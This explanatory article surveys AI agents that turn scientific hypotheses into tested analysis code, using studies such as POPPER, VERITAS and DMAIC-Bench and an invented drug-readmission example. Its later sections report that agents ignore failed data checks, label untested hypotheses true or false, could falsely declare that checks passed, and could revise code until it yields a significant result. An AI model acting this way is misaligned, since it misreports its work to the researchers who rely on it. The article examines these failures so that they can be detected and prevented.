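# Turning AI-generated hypotheses into analysis code that tests them

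## Why testing hypotheses has become the slow step

Automated hypothesis testing uses software to check whether data support a scientific claim. The software is now a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that responds to written requests with text or computer code. Researchers call the model an agent when it repeatedly writes code, runs it and uses the output to choose its next step. Since about 2024, several groups have built agents that propose scientific hypotheses. Some of these agents also test them, which has turned out to be harder.

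Suppose a model proposes that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use to signal one another to multiply. A biologist can understand this claim, but to test it someone has to choose a dataset, a comparison to make in it, and a calculation whose result could count against the claim. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests that its agent system, POPPER, designed for this hypothesis. The first looked for physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway, and found no sign of it. The second compared gene activity across human tissues and found a correlation. The third, on inherited variants that change how active ZAP70 is, never returned a result. The fourth linked rare variants in ZAP70 to immune traits.

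None of the four tests is conclusive. A gene can regulate a signal without its protein touching anything in that pathway, so the empty result of the first test is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The correlation in the second could arise because some tissues hold more T cells, the immune cells in which ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active. An analyst who ran only one test might well have dropped the hypothesis if it was the first, but would probably have kept it if it was the fourth.

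### What a test measures

A statistical test assesses whether the data justify rejecting a null hypothesis, which is usually a statement that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis would be that ZAP70 has no influence on interleukin-2. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER's search for physical contact gave a p-value of 1.0, the tissue comparison gave 0.0088, and the analysis of rare variants gave 0.00047.

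In an invented example, a public dataset holds blood cells from ten donors, and a laboratory has silenced the gene ZAP70 in half of each donor's cells. The analyst counts the donors whose silenced cells make less interleukin-2 than their untouched ones, and finds nine. Under the null hypothesis that the gene has no effect, each donor's level is equally likely to rise or fall. That gives 1,024 equally likely outcomes for the ten donors, 11 of which include nine or more falls, so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would reject it here.

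The false positive rate, also called the Type I error rate, is how often a procedure rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Eight falls out of ten would give a p-value of 0.055, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, so the test requires at least nine, and a gene with no effect will pass about 1% of the time. Power is how often a procedure detects an effect that is real. If silencing the gene truly lowers interleukin-2 in 80% of people, ten donors will show nine or more falls only 38% of the time. With twenty donors, the test requires at least fifteen falls, and power rises to 80%. A test that used the size of each fall as well as its direction would get some of that power from the original ten donors, but raising power mostly requires more data.

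The chance that a hypothesis is right depends on how plausible it was before the test as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.011 does not mean a 99% chance. Huang and colleagues note that the plausibility of model-written hypotheses varies a great deal. If one in a hundred of a model's proposals is true and the ten-donor test is run on a thousand of them, about four true hypotheses and eleven false ones will pass.

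### Cheap to propose, costly to check

A thousand proposals is a realistic number. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field through June 2026, cites one system that generated complete research papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers generated hypotheses in two natural sciences, and their answers converged in meaning. A long list of proposals may therefore contain few distinct ones. Even so, there are far more than anyone can test by hand.

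How much testing slows research depends on the effort needed to check each candidate. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search, where the result often comes back as soon as the candidate exists. Methods that generate and score candidates in bulk have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator runs each one and selects which to keep. For proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. With this kind of checking, the model can be wrong almost every time and still make progress, because the checker discards the failures.

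Biomedicine has no such checker. Fang and colleagues write that each test there is slow, costly and only partially informative. Because tests are slow, researchers can make fewer attempts. Results are also noisy, so two runs of the same experiment can disagree, which is why the ten-donor test needed twenty donors. The ZAP70 tests were only partially informative because they all checked consequences of the hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) attributes the difference to the axioms of mathematics, which fix in advance what a theorem means and so let a machine check it within a single framework, whereas biomedicine has no axioms to define a term like "regulates".

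Tests on existing data fall between these cases. The program may finish in minutes, as a proof checker does, but it returns a number even if it was the wrong program to run. Kong and colleagues list code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm as a recurring failure. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science*, researchers must redo the work to tell a supported answer from a misread or invented one. Testing therefore stays slow even when an agent writes the code. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI has made claims much easier to produce but not proportionally easier to verify.

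Two studies support that argument. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests agents on a synthetic biobank, an artificial collection of health and genetic records in which the right answers are known. The agents could perform most of the individual analyses in a search for drug targets, but they did not reliably make the judgments needed to turn those analyses into causal claims. Ding and colleagues examined what 24 research systems provided for a reviewer to check. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and leans towards AI research, where sharing code is normal, so other fields may well do worse.

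### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Much of this testing could be skipped if experts could pick out the good ideas by reading them. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well they can. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored written ideas for natural language processing research, which came from human experts and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from their preferred topics; 19 got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They had three months to carry it out, could change experimental details but not the core method, and submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who did not know where any idea had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

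| Mean score (1–10) | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every scale. After researchers carried them out, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while the human ideas' scores barely changed except for the overall score, which fell by 0.6. The difference between the two drops is significant on all four scales, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. Stricter reviewers in the second round cannot explain this difference, because the human ideas went through the same change of reviewers.

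It is much less certain that human ideas end up better, as the right-hand columns also seem to show, because the p-value depends on what the analyst counts as an observation. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human lead has a p-value of 0.01 on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. When each of the 43 ideas counts once, no difference is significant, with p-values from 0.175 to 0.586. The second method is sounder because four reviews of the same project are not four independent pieces of evidence about AI ideas in general. The first set of tests was also one-sided, checking only for lower AI scores, but halving the p-values in the second set would still leave them all above 0.05. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the statistical power to confirm a difference in final quality.

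The AI ideas fell so far because reviewers of an idea on paper tended to assume that the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had. One reviewer of the ideas on paper admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs that had gone almost unmentioned before. Six AI ideas had included evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out. Across the projects, scores on paper were mostly a weak guide to scores after execution, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

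All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other fields or to current systems. The weak link between first impressions and results is harder to dismiss, because the people who overrated the ideas were experts in the field. Yet the benchmarks for machine-written ideas that *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reviews still score qualities such as novelty, feasibility and impact. Testing the ideas instead takes a lot of skilled work. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours, even though every experiment in this field runs on a computer and the ideas were deliberately kept small.

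### From the AI Scientist to Robin

Agents could take over much of that labour, and people wanted machines to do so before language models existed. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robotic laboratory that formed hypotheses about yeast from a computer model, ran the experiments and interpreted the data. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular metabolic reactions. Adam worked in one narrow domain, and its builders had fixed the form its hypotheses could take.

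The AI Scientist, first released in 2024 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners, has a much wider range within machine learning. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and drafts a paper, though it can run only computational experiments. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. This was not an especially demanding test, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the team had picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. The system's common failures include incorrect implementations of the main idea, which are hard to spot in a finished paper.

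Two biomedical systems followed in *Nature* in May 2026, and they divide the work differently. Google's Co-Scientist only proposes hypotheses and protocols. Its agents generate, criticise and rank the hypotheses, which are then tested in laboratory experiments (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the resulting data. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) states that the system chose the experiments and analysed the data while people did the physical work. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), credits both systems with interpreting experimental results. But Gottweis and colleagues present Co-Scientist as a generator of hypotheses, and Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed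 with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) also treats evaluating data as Robin's step beyond Co-Scientist.

### Is analysis really the tighter limit?

People still had to run Robin's experiments, and many researchers think this is the real limit. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that once ideas take almost no effort to generate, the backlog will move to laboratory experiments. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone has to confirm them with heavy calculation or by making the material. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design. Clinical trials need volunteers, and treatments aimed at ever narrower groups of patients divide the pool of volunteers, which makes adequate statistical power harder to reach.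 Some costs have fallen, such as the price of sequencing a genome, which is down by several orders of magnitude, but better analysis code would not have produced the extra ten donors in the example above.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) likewise calls laboratory validation the primary bottleneck in biological discovery, and *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that more computing power without enough experiments may only pile up poorly tested hypotheses. Tomašev and colleagues want AI systems to use existing data and simulations to filter hypotheses before testing them experimentally. They caution that records of what happened under past conditions establish correlations, not causes, unless the analyst adds restrictive assumptions. Agents are also good at finding flaws in simulations that yield a high score without a real result.

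In Google DeepMind's announcement of its system, *Co-Scientist* (2026), the bottleneck is instead finding the right idea. Good ideas can be scarce even when AI generates ideas easily, and the results of Si and colleagues suggest that even experts struggle to identify the good ones before testing. The bottleneck may also vary within biomedicine. Gottweis and colleagues classed one of their three Co-Scientist problems as limited by data, another by experiments, and the third by both data and computation.

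There is a strong case that laboratory capacity is the tighter limit wherever the decisive data do not yet exist. Analyzing existing data is no less important in those cases, because it determines what the laboratory will work on. In the example of a thousand proposals, fifteen would go forward to the bench, and eleven of those would be false.

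## Turning a hypothesis into a specification a program can test

A specification, written and fixed before the code runs, states which records to include, which columns represent the concepts in the hypothesis, what number to calculate, and which values of that number would count against the claim. An agent given only a one-sentence hypothesis has to make these decisions itself, and readers of its result may never learn what it decided.

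The following example and its numbers are invented. A group of hospitals wants to test the hypothesis that *patients given drug X are readmitted less often within 30 days*. Drug X is a tablet that some heart-failure patients take home, and the group has discharge records from every ward.

### Splitting the sentence

*DiscoveryBench* (2024), a set of data-analysis tasks for agents, divides a hypothesis into a context, variables and a relationship. The context is the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as "for men over the age of 30". The variables are a target and one or more others that may explain it. The relationship is how the variables are connected, such as "inversely proportional". Huang and colleagues use the same scheme in POPPER. For "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue", the context is immune tissue, the variables are VAV1 and interleukin-2 production,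 and the relationship is "regulates".

For drug X, the variables are whether a patient received the drug and whether the patient came back within 30 days. The relationship is that patients who received the drug come back less often. The hypothesis gives almost no context, and under the DiscoveryBench scheme an unstated context means the whole dataset. The test would then compare heart-failure patients on drug X with, among others, new mothers, who never take the drug and rarely return, so the drug would look worse than it is.

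Some hypotheses contain more than one claim. "Drug X reduces readmissions in patients over 75 but not in younger ones" contains two, and each needs its own test. The hypothesis holds only if both claims do.

The words of a hypothesis also rarely match the column names. In a DiscoveryBench task about plant invasions in Catalonia, "land use" corresponds to a column for habitat type. Other concepts have no column, so the program has to compute them from the columns that exist, as it would compute body mass index from height and weight. Readmission within 30 days, for example, has to be computed because the records hold only admission and discharge dates. The best system scored 25% on DiscoveryBench in 2024, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites a later best of 33.7. Those tasks also require the agent to discover part of the hypothesis, so the scores reflect more than the difficulty of matching words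 to columns.

### Writing it out in full

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) says a rigorous test requires the analyst to turn each concept into a measurable feature, control for covariates (other characteristics that could affect the outcome), run a test that matches the claim, and check how much the result depends on the assumptions. The specification for drug X settles the first three in advance. Its central entry is the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate.

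| Item | Entry for drug X (invented) |
|---|---|
| Context | Adults who leave one of the group's hospitals after treatment for heart failure, 2023–2025 |
| Variables | Drug X at discharge; emergency readmission within 30 days |
| Relationship | Lower with drug X |
| Measurable implication | Among comparable patients, a smaller share of those who leave with drug X come back within 30 days |
| Null hypothesis | The two shares are equal |
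| Alternative | The shares differ; the hypothesis predicts a lower one with drug X |
| Columns | Drug X appears in `discharge_meds`; the patient's next `admit_date` falls 1 to 30 days after `discharge_date`; `admit_type` is "emergency" |
| Population | The first qualifying discharge of each patient |
| Exclusions | Patients who died in hospital, moved to another hospital, or took drug X before admission |
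| Deaths after discharge | Count as not readmitted, and report separately for each group |
| Covariates | Age band, kidney function and number of admissions in the previous year |
| Estimand | Readmission risk with drug X minus risk without it, calculated within each covariate group and averaged using the mix of patients who received drug X |
| Test | A 95% confidence interval for that difference, meaning a range of values compatible with the data |
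| Supports the hypothesis | The whole interval lies below zero |
| Counts against it | The interval includes zero or lies above it, and excludes any fall of 5 percentage points or more |
| Inconclusive | Any other interval |
| Stop, and report "not testable", if | `discharge_meds` is blank for more than 10% of patients, or either group has fewer than 820 |

The specification has a line on deaths because patients who die after discharge cannot be readmitted. A drug that killed frail patients in their first week at home would reduce readmissions, so it would look useful from the main result alone. The covariates all describe patients before they left hospital, since adjusting for something the drug changes could remove part of its effect. The minimum of 820 patients per group gives the test about 80% power to detect a fall in readmissions from 18% to 13%.

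A shorter document would leave many analysis choices open. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents given the hypothesis, dataset and estimand still chose how to clean the data, handle missing values, select covariates and fit the model. Researchers preregister a study by depositing a plan like this one before they see the results. At least one pipeline for causal questions generates its code directly from a structured protocol.

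The decision rule needs the most thought, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect large enough to matter or that the test had too little power to detect one. To separate these cases, *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026), a system that tests hypotheses on medical images, first sets a smallest effect size of interest, the smallest effect that would matter in practice. It labels a significant result "supported" if the effect is in the predicted direction and "refuted" if it is in the opposite direction. It labels a non-significant result "refuted" if the test had at least 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest, and "underpowered" otherwise. A fourth label, "invalid", covers untestable hypotheses and failed runs. In one example from the paper, a comparison with 13 patients had 38% power, so it provided almost no evidence against the hypothesis,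 but yes-or-no scoring would count it as a correct rejection.

The VERITAS rule is clearly better than "significant or not", but it can still lead to a hypothesis being marked as refuted too early. Suppose 15% of 1,000 patients on drug X come back, against 18% of 1,000 others. The difference is not significant, and the test has 87% power to detect a 5-point fall, so the result under the VERITAS rule would be "refuted". Yet the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, so a 5-point fall is still possible. The result would be inconclusive under the specification above.

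### Two readings of "less often"

The specification counts patients who come back at least once. "Less often" could equally refer to the number of readmissions, which is a different count because some patients return two or three times in a month. The counts below are again invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the two groups have the same mix of ages, kidney function and earlier admissions, so adjustment changes nothing.

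| | Drug X | No drug X |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Came back once | 50 | 160 |
| Came back twice | 40 | 20 |
| Came back three times | 30 | 0 |
| Patients who came back at all | 120 | 180 |
| Total readmissions | 220 | 200 |

If the estimand is the difference in the share of patients who return, drug X lowers that share from 18% to 12%. The interval for the difference is a fall of 2.9 to 9.1 points, which supports the hypothesis. If the estimand is the difference in readmissions per 100 patients, drug X raises the number from 20 to 22. The interval runs from 2.9 fewer to 6.9 more. With the same margin of five readmissions per 100 patients, this result counts against the hypothesis.

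Both programs would be free of bugs. A patient deciding whether to take the tablet probably cares about the share who return, while a manager planning beds cares about the total. "Given" could also mean that the doctor prescribed the drug, the patient collected it, or the patient took it. Someone who knows why the question matters has to choose between these meanings, preferably before seeing any results.

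### When a significant result supports nothing

An agent often tests a hypothesis indirectly, through something that should follow from it. Huang and colleagues require that if the main null hypothesis (H₀) is true, the null hypothesis of each derived test (h₀) must also be true, written H₀ ⟹ h₀. Evidence against h₀ is then also evidence against H₀. Without this condition, a test can correctly reject h₀ even though the main hypothesis is false.

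A plausible test of drug X can break the condition. Suppose an agent reasons that patients who stay on the drug should benefit most, so it compares patients who renewed their prescription on day 14 with patients who never received the drug. Suppose also that the drug does nothing, and that 180 of every 1,000 patients are readmitted within 30 days whether they take it or not. Of 1,000 patients given drug X, 100 are readmitted before day 14 and never renew. The other 900 all renew, and 80 of them are readmitted later. The agent finds a readmission rate of 8.9% among patients who renewed and 18% among patients who never received the drug, with a p-value far below one in a million.

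The derived null, that the two groups return equally often, is false even though the drug has no effect. Patients who renewed had already gone two weeks without a readmission, while the comparison group included patients who returned during those weeks. More data would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Counting readmissions from day 14 for everyone, and excluding patients who had returned by then, fixes the problem. If the comparison patients return at the same pace, the rate is then 8.9% in both groups.

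The implication is easy to check in the wrong direction. Suppose the hypothesis is that drug X reduces readmissions by lowering blood pressure. If patients who take it don't have lower blood pressure, that is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. If they do, that is very little support, because a drug can lower blood pressure and leave readmissions unchanged. Huang and colleagues describe one of POPPER's self-checks as confirming that the main hypothesis implies the derived one, which is the wrong direction for a system that counts rejected null hypotheses as support. But the instructions they gave the agent use the right direction, having it check whether the test is also null if the main hypothesis is null.

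POPPER also uses a language model to score each proposed test's relevance before running it, but some bad tests still get through. A model-assisted review of 128 failed runs attributed 17.2% of them to tests that broke the implication. The correlation between ZAP70 and interleukin-2 across tissues arguably breaks it too, since differences in T cell content alone could produce that correlation.

A valid plan can also go wrong when the agent writes the code. For the gene RAB39A, POPPER planned to test whether nearby genetic variants affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The agent that ran the test instead looked at variants that change the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not produce interleukin-2. It found a very strong signal that was irrelevant to whether RAB39A regulates interleukin-2, and POPPER accepted a false hypothesis.

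### How much gets lost in translation

If a theory's wording determined what the program should do, two models translating the same text would write programs that behave alike. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment in August 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, translated short accounts of five psychological theories, including one about how people keep track of where a memory came from. Each program consisted of 11 equations, each with at most six of 823 permitted terms, so differences in coding style could not affect the comparison. The models wrote 320 programs across 16 randomised blocks.

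Half of the accounts were in connected prose. The other half presented the same statements under labels for what to hold fixed, what to change, and which direction the response should take. Panossian then changed the inputs of each program and recorded the effect on its outputs. If the translation were reliable, one model's program for a theory should behave more like the other model's program for that theory than like programs for the other four. It did so in between 47% and 52% of comparisons, which is about what chance would give and below the preregistered threshold of 80%.

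The labels did not help reliably. Only 19 of 108 preregistered criteria passed. When two inputs changed together, the labelled format brought the two models' programs closer together (p = 0.0013), but the improvement fell below the preregistered minimum under a second method of scaling the outputs. For every output, between 68% and 96% of the recorded responses were exactly zero, which weakens the experiment because programs that barely respond are hard to tell apart. Panossian also ran no positive control to show that the method could have detected good agreement.

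*Transformed in Translation* (Panossian, September 2026), a reanalysis of the same programs, suggests that the theories did influence the equations. Panossian trained a classifier on features of the equations and tested it on blocks it had not seen. The classifier identified the source theory for 78.8% of the programs, where guessing would give 20%, and which model had written the program for 96.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Most of this information came from the size of the program, such as its number of terms. So the equations depend on the theory but also heavily on the translator, and a classifier can detect the theory's influence even when the two models' programs respond differently.

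The equations in the original accounts specify how a program responds at one moment, but not how that response affects the next. In the reanalysis, Panossian therefore ran the same 320 programs under 33 update rules. Rankings of the programs by the size of their final state mostly agreed from one rule to another, with a median correlation of 0.73. Rankings by how reliably the programs settled down barely agreed, with a median of 0.05, so a claim that one theory predicts more stable behaviour than another could depend almost entirely on an update rule that the theory doesn't specify.

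These programs were built from broad psychological theories in a very restricted language, and a narrow claim about readmissions leaves less room for interpretation. But the same problem appears in ordinary analysis requests. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) studies code for particle physics, where a program selects collisions that meet a list of conditions and then measures them. One request was to reject collisions containing jets (sprays of particles) that carry the mark of a bottom quark. It did not specify whether this meant all jets or only those that had passed an earlier cut on momentum and angle. Hammad and Nojiri examined four programs for this request in detail. Of two that they rated as passes, one checked all jets and the other checked only those that had passed the cut.

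The fourth program measured the wrong angle. The request was for the angle between a pair of tau particles and a pair of jets, with each pair combined into one object. The program ran and produced a number, but it was the angle between the leading tau and the leading jet.

Hammad and Nojiri also tried having a model find the open choices before any code is written. Their "Golden Axe" module picks out up to three ambiguous phrases and offers the user two readings of each to choose from. For drug X, a good question would be whether "less often" means fewer patients who return or fewer returns in total. In a version without examples from physics, six models produced 172 reports of ambiguous phrases on a single request over 60 runs. Hammad and Nojiri, with help from ChatGPT, classed 38 as useful, 79 as partly useful and 55 as off-target. The two largest models produced 30 of the 38 useful ones.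 All six are open-weight models well behind current systems, so the success rate should be higher now. The more lasting difficulty may be that the questions often concerned a real choice but were badly posed, or concerned something the request had already settled.

Both groups of experiments tried to make requests clearer, with different results. Panossian's labels rearranged existing statements. Hammad and Nojiri added missing content, such as an instruction to build the combined tau pair once and reuse it, and they report that repeated runs became more consistent. This is weak evidence because they did not run a controlled comparison, but it fits the drug X example, where putting "less often" under a heading called "Relationship" would not tell a program what to count.

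### When the data cannot answer

Sometimes no specification can test a hypothesis because the data lack something essential. If the hospital records did not list the medicines patients took home, the right answer for drug X would be that the hypothesis cannot be tested with these data. Wang, Danek and Sun (2025) measured how often agents give that answer in *BIODSA-1K*. Their benchmark contains 1,029 hypotheses from published biomedical studies, and an agent must label each one true, false or non-verifiable. They also built a set of 100 untestable hypotheses by pairing claims with datasets from unrelated studies.

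Agents that wrote a program in a single attempt recognised 57% of these when built on o3-mini and 63% when built on GPT-4o. The best agent, which planned its analysis and revised it as results came in, recognised 92%. When the single-attempt agents' code failed to run, they still called the hypothesis true or false about 13% of the time.

An agent can fairly easily detect while planning that a claim has been paired with an unrelated dataset, because the necessary columns are absent. VERITAS requires its agents to mark each plan testable or untestable and list what is missing, and an untestable plan ends the run. Problems are harder to detect when the columns exist and only a calculation can show that they are unfit for use. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control. For example, an agent might have to check that a measuring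 instrument is precise enough before analysing its readings. Each case in which the check fails has a matching one in which it passes, so an agent cannot do well by always stopping.

Across 13 recent models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when the data allowed the next analysis, and 19% of the time when the data did not. In 174 of the errors, the agent had correctly reported the failed check before going ahead. The scoring is strict, since running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent never uses the result. But experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped (interval 31% to 61%).

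Telling the agents that they could stop helped some of them. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy when it should have stopped rose from 17% to 44%, and it didn't get worse at continuing. The model that gained most went from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy when it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 models still stopped correctly less than half the time.

In a few tasks, Peng and colleagues had a separate program withhold the later data until the agent declared that the check had passed. No agent got around this program, although an agent could still falsely declare that the check had passed. For drug X, a program could run the checks itself. Counting the patients in each group and the blanks in `discharge_meds` does not require knowing who was readmitted, so the program could withhold all later admissions until both checks had passed.

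## Writing and running the analysis code

An agent turns a finished specification into a working program by repeatedly running and revising code. This process is good at removing crashes but much worse at keeping the program faithful to the specification. The systems in this section differ mainly in how they check that faithfulness.

For drug X, the program might look like this:

```
stays    = hospital stays of adults treated for heart failure, discharged 2023–2025
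stays    = stays minus deaths in hospital, transfers, earlier users of drug X
patients = earliest remaining stay of each patient

if discharge_meds is blank for more than 10% of patients: stop, "not testable"
treated, untreated = split patients by whether discharge_meds lists drug X
if either group has fewer than 820 patients: stop, "not testable"

returned = next admit_date is 1–30 days after discharge_date
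           and admit_type is "emergency"
report deaths within 30 days of discharge, for each group

for each combination g of age band, kidney function, earlier admissions:
    gap[g]    = share returned among treated − share returned among untreated
    weight[g] = number of treated patients in g
effect    = average of gap, weighted by weight
low, high = 95% confidence interval for effect

if high < 0:              "supports the hypothesis"
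else if low > −5 points:  "counts against it"
else:                     "inconclusive"
```

Writing this code shows that the specification has no rule for patients whose `discharge_meds` is blank when they make up less than 10% of the total. The line that splits the patients puts them all in the untreated group, although some probably took drug X. Another program might drop them. An agent will choose between these options without mentioning it unless instructed to ask.

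### From the data file to the last run

The agent starts with the schema, which lists each column's name, type and description. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) built a system that recomputes published results. Its model is given the codebook, the column names and the first five rows. In data from a group of hospitals, five rows would be enough to show that `admit_date` holds dates, but not that one hospital writes the day before the month.

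The next step is to plan the analysis. In *Development of an LLM-Based System for Automatic Code Generation from HEP Publications* (2026), Saito, Kishimoto and Tanaka use a planner that divides a particle-physics analysis into subtasks and gives each a completion criterion. For drug X, one criterion could be that every patient appears exactly once.

The agent then writes code and runs it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can access. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each run its own container with fixed limits on memory and time. The agent can read the data files but not change them, and it saves its work in a separate folder. The session keeps its variables between steps, so a large file has to load only once. But a script can then depend on a variable left over from a step the agent has since deleted, so it is worth running the final version once from an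 empty session.

If the code crashes, the agent gets the error message and the line that caused it. If the code finishes, the agent has to judge whether the resulting numbers make sense. In either case, it can revise the code and run it again. Kubota and colleagues send the model its latest attempt and its best one so far, so that a bad revision doesn't lose earlier progress.

The loop ends when the agent considers the task complete or hits a limit on steps or time, according to *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Agents sometimes stop too early or get stuck repeating a failed step. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label what went wrong in 260 long biology analyses. Both problems were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in the whole set. Among the 65 best runs, one stopped too early and none got stuck.

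### Why "the code ran" is a weak stopping rule

A program that finishes without an error may still be wrong, and Saito and colleagues measured the gap between running and being correct. Their agents had to write code that selects a particular decay of the Higgs boson from 1,000 simulated collisions, of which a hand-written program had selected 235. The agents were given the selection criteria and the list of available variables, so they did not have to work out the physics. After each subtask, a language model acting as a validator checked both the code and its output.

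In 30 runs across three models, 17 got stuck on a subtask and 13 produced a finished program. All 13 programs passed the validator, but only five selected the same 235 collisions, so a user who accepted any program that ran would have been wrong more often than right. These were fairly small open-weight models, and a current frontier model should do better.

Nie and colleagues similarly found that in harder prediction contests, agents submitted a valid entry more than 60% of the time but almost never won a medal, because they tended to stop at the first simple solution that worked. In bioinformatics tasks, over 80% of the failures the researchers annotated came from misunderstanding a concept in the field or misusing one of its software libraries. Such mistakes often produce no error message, so a repair loop has nothing to act on.

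### How a repair can change the question

The quickest way to fix a crash may be to change what the program measures. Suppose 1,000 patients received drug X and about as many did not. Sixty of the treated patients are over 85 with severe kidney disease, and the records include no untreated patients like them. When the program calculates the share of untreated patients in that group who returned, it divides by zero and stops.

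An agent could fix this by skipping the group. If drug X lowers readmissions by 4 percentage points among the other 940 treated patients, the program would then report a fall of 4.0 points, but only for that part of the population. The agent could instead replace the missing share with zero, a common way to suppress this kind of error. Because 18 of the 60 treated patients in the group were readmitted, the program would then record a rise of 30 points for the group and an overall fall of only 2.0 points. Only the first result supports the hypothesis, but both programs run, and neither repair is in the specification.

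Repair also goes wrong when the agent revises its code toward an expected answer. In the system of Kubota and colleagues, a language model scores each attempt from 0 to 100 on how closely it matches the published table, and the loop continues until the score passes 95 or the attempts run out. This is reasonable for replication, which aims to recover what the original researchers did, though the loop could still reach the right numbers by an incorrect method. A new hypothesis has no published table to match. If the agent treats a significant effect in the predicted direction as a sign that the code works, the same loop will keep revising the code until it finds one.

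An agent can safely fix how the program reads a date or loads a library on its own, but any change to the population, outcome, comparison or test should go back to the specification, where a person can see it and decide. The agent would then report that 60 patients have no comparison group, which the hospitals would want to know anyway.

### One script or many

The cheapest approach is to ask for the whole script once and run it. In *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 causal questions, each with a real dataset, for about $0.15 per question. When the question specified what to estimate, 26 of the 33 scripts produced a complete result. One attempt may well be enough for a short analysis of a clean table if someone will read the script anyway.

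A repair loop costs more because the model rereads the growing record of its work at every turn. On the study-sized tasks of Koch and colleagues, agents averaged 695 turns, 6.8 hours and $43 per task, and the most expensive attempt cost $525. These figures are high mostly because the tasks are large. The loop is worth its cost when mistakes are obvious, as with a missing column or an incompatible file format.

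Another option is to write several programs independently and choose among them, which multiplies the work by the number of programs. This works well when the criterion for choosing doesn't depend on the hypothesis. For a prediction task, the criterion can be the score on held-out data. For a task without such a score, agreement between programs can help, as the results of Saito and colleagues suggest. One of their models produced three correct programs and two wrong ones, and another produced two correct and one wrong. Correct programs select identical collisions, so taking the most common answer would have been right for both models. The third model finished five programs, all of them wrong, so voting could not have helped. The p-value must never be the criterion, because picking the program with the smallest one favours whichever program happened to exaggerate the effect.

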